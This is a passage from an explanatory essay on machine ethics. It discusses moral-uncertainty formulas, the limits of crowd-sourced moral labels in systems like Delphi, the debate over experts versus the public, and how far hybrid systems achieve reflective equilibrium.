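Baum and Slavkovik give a formula that covers uncertainty about morality as well as about facts:

*u*(*a*) = Σ Pr(*c*, *v*) · *v*(*a*, *c*)

Here *a* is an option, *c* a possible state of the world and *v* a moral view. The formula multiplies the value each view gives the option in each state by the probability of that combination of state and view, then adds the results. People's choices in crash dilemmas could help to estimate *v*, but they provide no evidence about the probabilities. The formula also assumes that different moral views can be measured on the same scale, so that "slightly bad" in one view is comparable with "slightly bad" in another.

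Judgements about written scenes may be poor evidence of what people value. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Neither set of answers is obviously the right standard. People might judge more wisely on paper because they are calmer, or they might overlook something they would notice in the situation.

Baum and Slavkovik's model also allows for cases in which every option is impermissible. The machine may then choose the least objectionable option, postpone the decision or ask a person. A care robot can often ask, but Ben Byford, who co-wrote the 2019 response, points out that people cannot react fast enough when a car is about to crash. He also cites research that casts doubt on whether passengers would stay alert. People would therefore have to decide the car's policy beforehand, when they have time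 to debate it.

Talat and colleagues object that crowd workers neither control nor know about the new verdicts a model produces from their answers. The model cannot be held responsible for them either. The Andersons argue that blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on its designers and builders. That assigns responsibility, but the people affected still need a way to challenge a decision, which is hard when the verdict is hidden inside a larger system.

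### Does a robot need to be a moral agent?

Some critics think teaching robots moral reasoning is unnecessary. Talat and colleagues point out that seat belts save lives without understanding ethics. Designers could build similar safety features into robots and leave moral reasoning to people.

In 2018 the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents, including that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm and would reason better than people. They distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns that a caller may be having a heart attack. The situation is morally charged because lives depend on Corti's advice, but a person makes the decision.

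The Andersons accept the distinction but deny that they want to hand every such role to a machine. They think autonomous machines will inevitably do things that matter morally, so machine ethics will be needed. They also agree that these machines are not full ethical agents, because they lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They consider this an advantage, since they don't want a machine to be able to choose to act unethically.

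Their co-authors defend the research on different grounds. Adam Poulsen argues that a therapy dog helps people in a care home without moral reasoning, but that a dog able to understand each resident's values would be even better. He would not give a surgical robot this ability, because changing its plan during an operation could hurt the patient. Fabio Fossa argues that automating a task that requires moral agency from a person necessarily gives the machine a moral role. Winfield, who built some of the robots described earlier, defends the research as science but doubts that using such machines in the real world is wise.

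The seat-belt comparison works well for the surgical robot and many factory robots, but less well for the reminder robot, which has no simply safe setting because reminding a patient, staying silent and calling a doctor can each wrong somebody. Designers could still write a fixed rule for these choices, and Talat and colleagues would not object to a machine that follows moral guidelines without reasoning about them. The Andersons' robot comes close to this, since it applies a short principle that people can read in advance. The main disagreement is about whether a machine should extend its rule to cases nobody foresaw or stop and ask.

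### Experts or the public?

Crowd workers can supply far more labels than experts, but they are often a narrow group. In *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser et al. gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. In very small groups, chance also matters, as the crash study with only two raters suggests.

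Crowd labels can also mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which Talat and colleagues point out is sensible health advice but not a moral verdict. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of social norms, citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between morality and convention. Olson and Forbus relied on that distinction when they tested their axioms. A robot needs a similar distinction because it should adopt a new household's customs about shoes but should not learn cruelty from it.

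In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan call Delphi's answers a statistical amalgam of conflicting opinions. They object that its makers ignored ethical expertise and dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" in the first version of the Delphi paper. The philosopher Regina Rini co-authored the revised version, which discusses ethical theory at length.

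But experts do not clearly give better verdicts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cited evidence that ethicists are as prone to bias as other people, and in the study by Kilov and colleagues, members of the public did not prefer philosophers' answers. The Andersons' five ethicists could easily share assumptions that a larger or more varied panel would question. Experts' main advantage may be that they can name the relevant features and give reasons, as the engineering board did. Other people can check those reasons, which a vote alone does not provide.

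Both kinds of training set tend to lose disagreement, because the Andersons leave out contested cases and labels in crowd datasets are often decided by majority vote. Delphi+ is a partial exception, because its training data kept different answers to the same query. Keeping the disagreement gives a robot a reason to ask for help, though it does not show which side is right.

A sensible approach would use experts to identify what matters in a type of case, use a broad sample of people to show where opinion divides, and let the person affected decide matters that are theirs to decide. None of the systems described so far combines all three.

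### How far do hybrids reach reflective equilibrium?

Talat and colleagues also object that a standard built from conflicting judgements will be inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues reply that only the final principles need to be consistent. Scientists also begin with conflicting observations, and resolve them with better samples or better theories. The corresponding method in ethics is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described in 1971 as working "from both ends", because either a principle or a judgement about a case may have to be revised.

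*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a fuller version of the method. People start from their immediate moral reactions and discard those that probably result from haste, self-interest, pressure or faulty thinking. They compare the remaining judgements with moral principles and with scientific or philosophical background theories. When these conflict, people may revise any of them, and they continue until all three fit together. The background theories need support that is largely independent of the moral views being examined, because otherwise a group could satisfy the method just by making its principles fit its prejudices.

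Suppose a care home starts with the principle that its robot must never repeat what a resident says in private. Then a resident tells the robot about a plan to take an overdose that night. Nearly everyone judges that the robot should alert a nurse, so the home adds an exception to the principle. Suppose staff also judge that the robot may ignore complaints of pain from residents with dementia, which conflicts with the principle that every resident's pain matters. If medical research shows that such complaints are usually accurate, the staff should change their judgement and keep the principle.

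A robot's software would need to support both kinds of revision. Most of the systems described earlier allow only one:

| System | Can a judgement change a principle? | Can a principle change a judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Yes, the program revises its principle to fit new cases | No, only the ethicist can change a label |
| Dargasz's agent | Yes, a correction can add a rule or change the ranking | No, the agent always accepts the correction |
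| Olson and Forbus's system | No, the axioms are fixed | Yes, an axiom blocks beliefs that conflict with it |
| Delphi+ | No, it has no explicit principles | Only indirectly, when researchers choose which answers people should review |
| DelphiHYBRID | No, but learned verdicts can outvote a rule in a particular case | Not permanently, but a rule can help to defeat a learned verdict in a particular case |

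DelphiHYBRID looks most like reflective equilibrium, because rules and learned verdicts can each override the other, but neither the rules nor the model is revised afterwards. If a rule helps to override Delphi's verdict on genocide, for example, the training labels and the model stay the same, so Delphi will make the same mistake next time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi itself does not carry out both sides of the method, and present their hybrids as first steps.

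*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) explains why better optimisation would not close this gap. An optimiser searches for the best solution to an objective that someone has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium also revises the principles and judgements. DelphiHYBRID, for example, finds the highest-scoring set of verdicts but cannot assess whether its weights of 3 and 1 were reasonable.

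Other researchers have proposed using reflective equilibrium more directly. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) suggests basing training algorithms for large models on it, with a set of high-priority ethical principles imposed top-down. If those principles always overrode judgements about particular cases, however, the adjustment would again run in only one direction. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes that systems for helping people make decisions combine reflective equilibrium with software that can reflect on its own operation.

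Involving people is probably the realistic option for now. GenEth already has the ethicist resolve contradictions between two cases, and it could do the same for conflicts between a label and a principle. If a single label forced it to add a clause that no other case supports, it could show the ethicist the clause and have them recheck the label. The ethicist might find a mistake, or an exception that the principle should keep.
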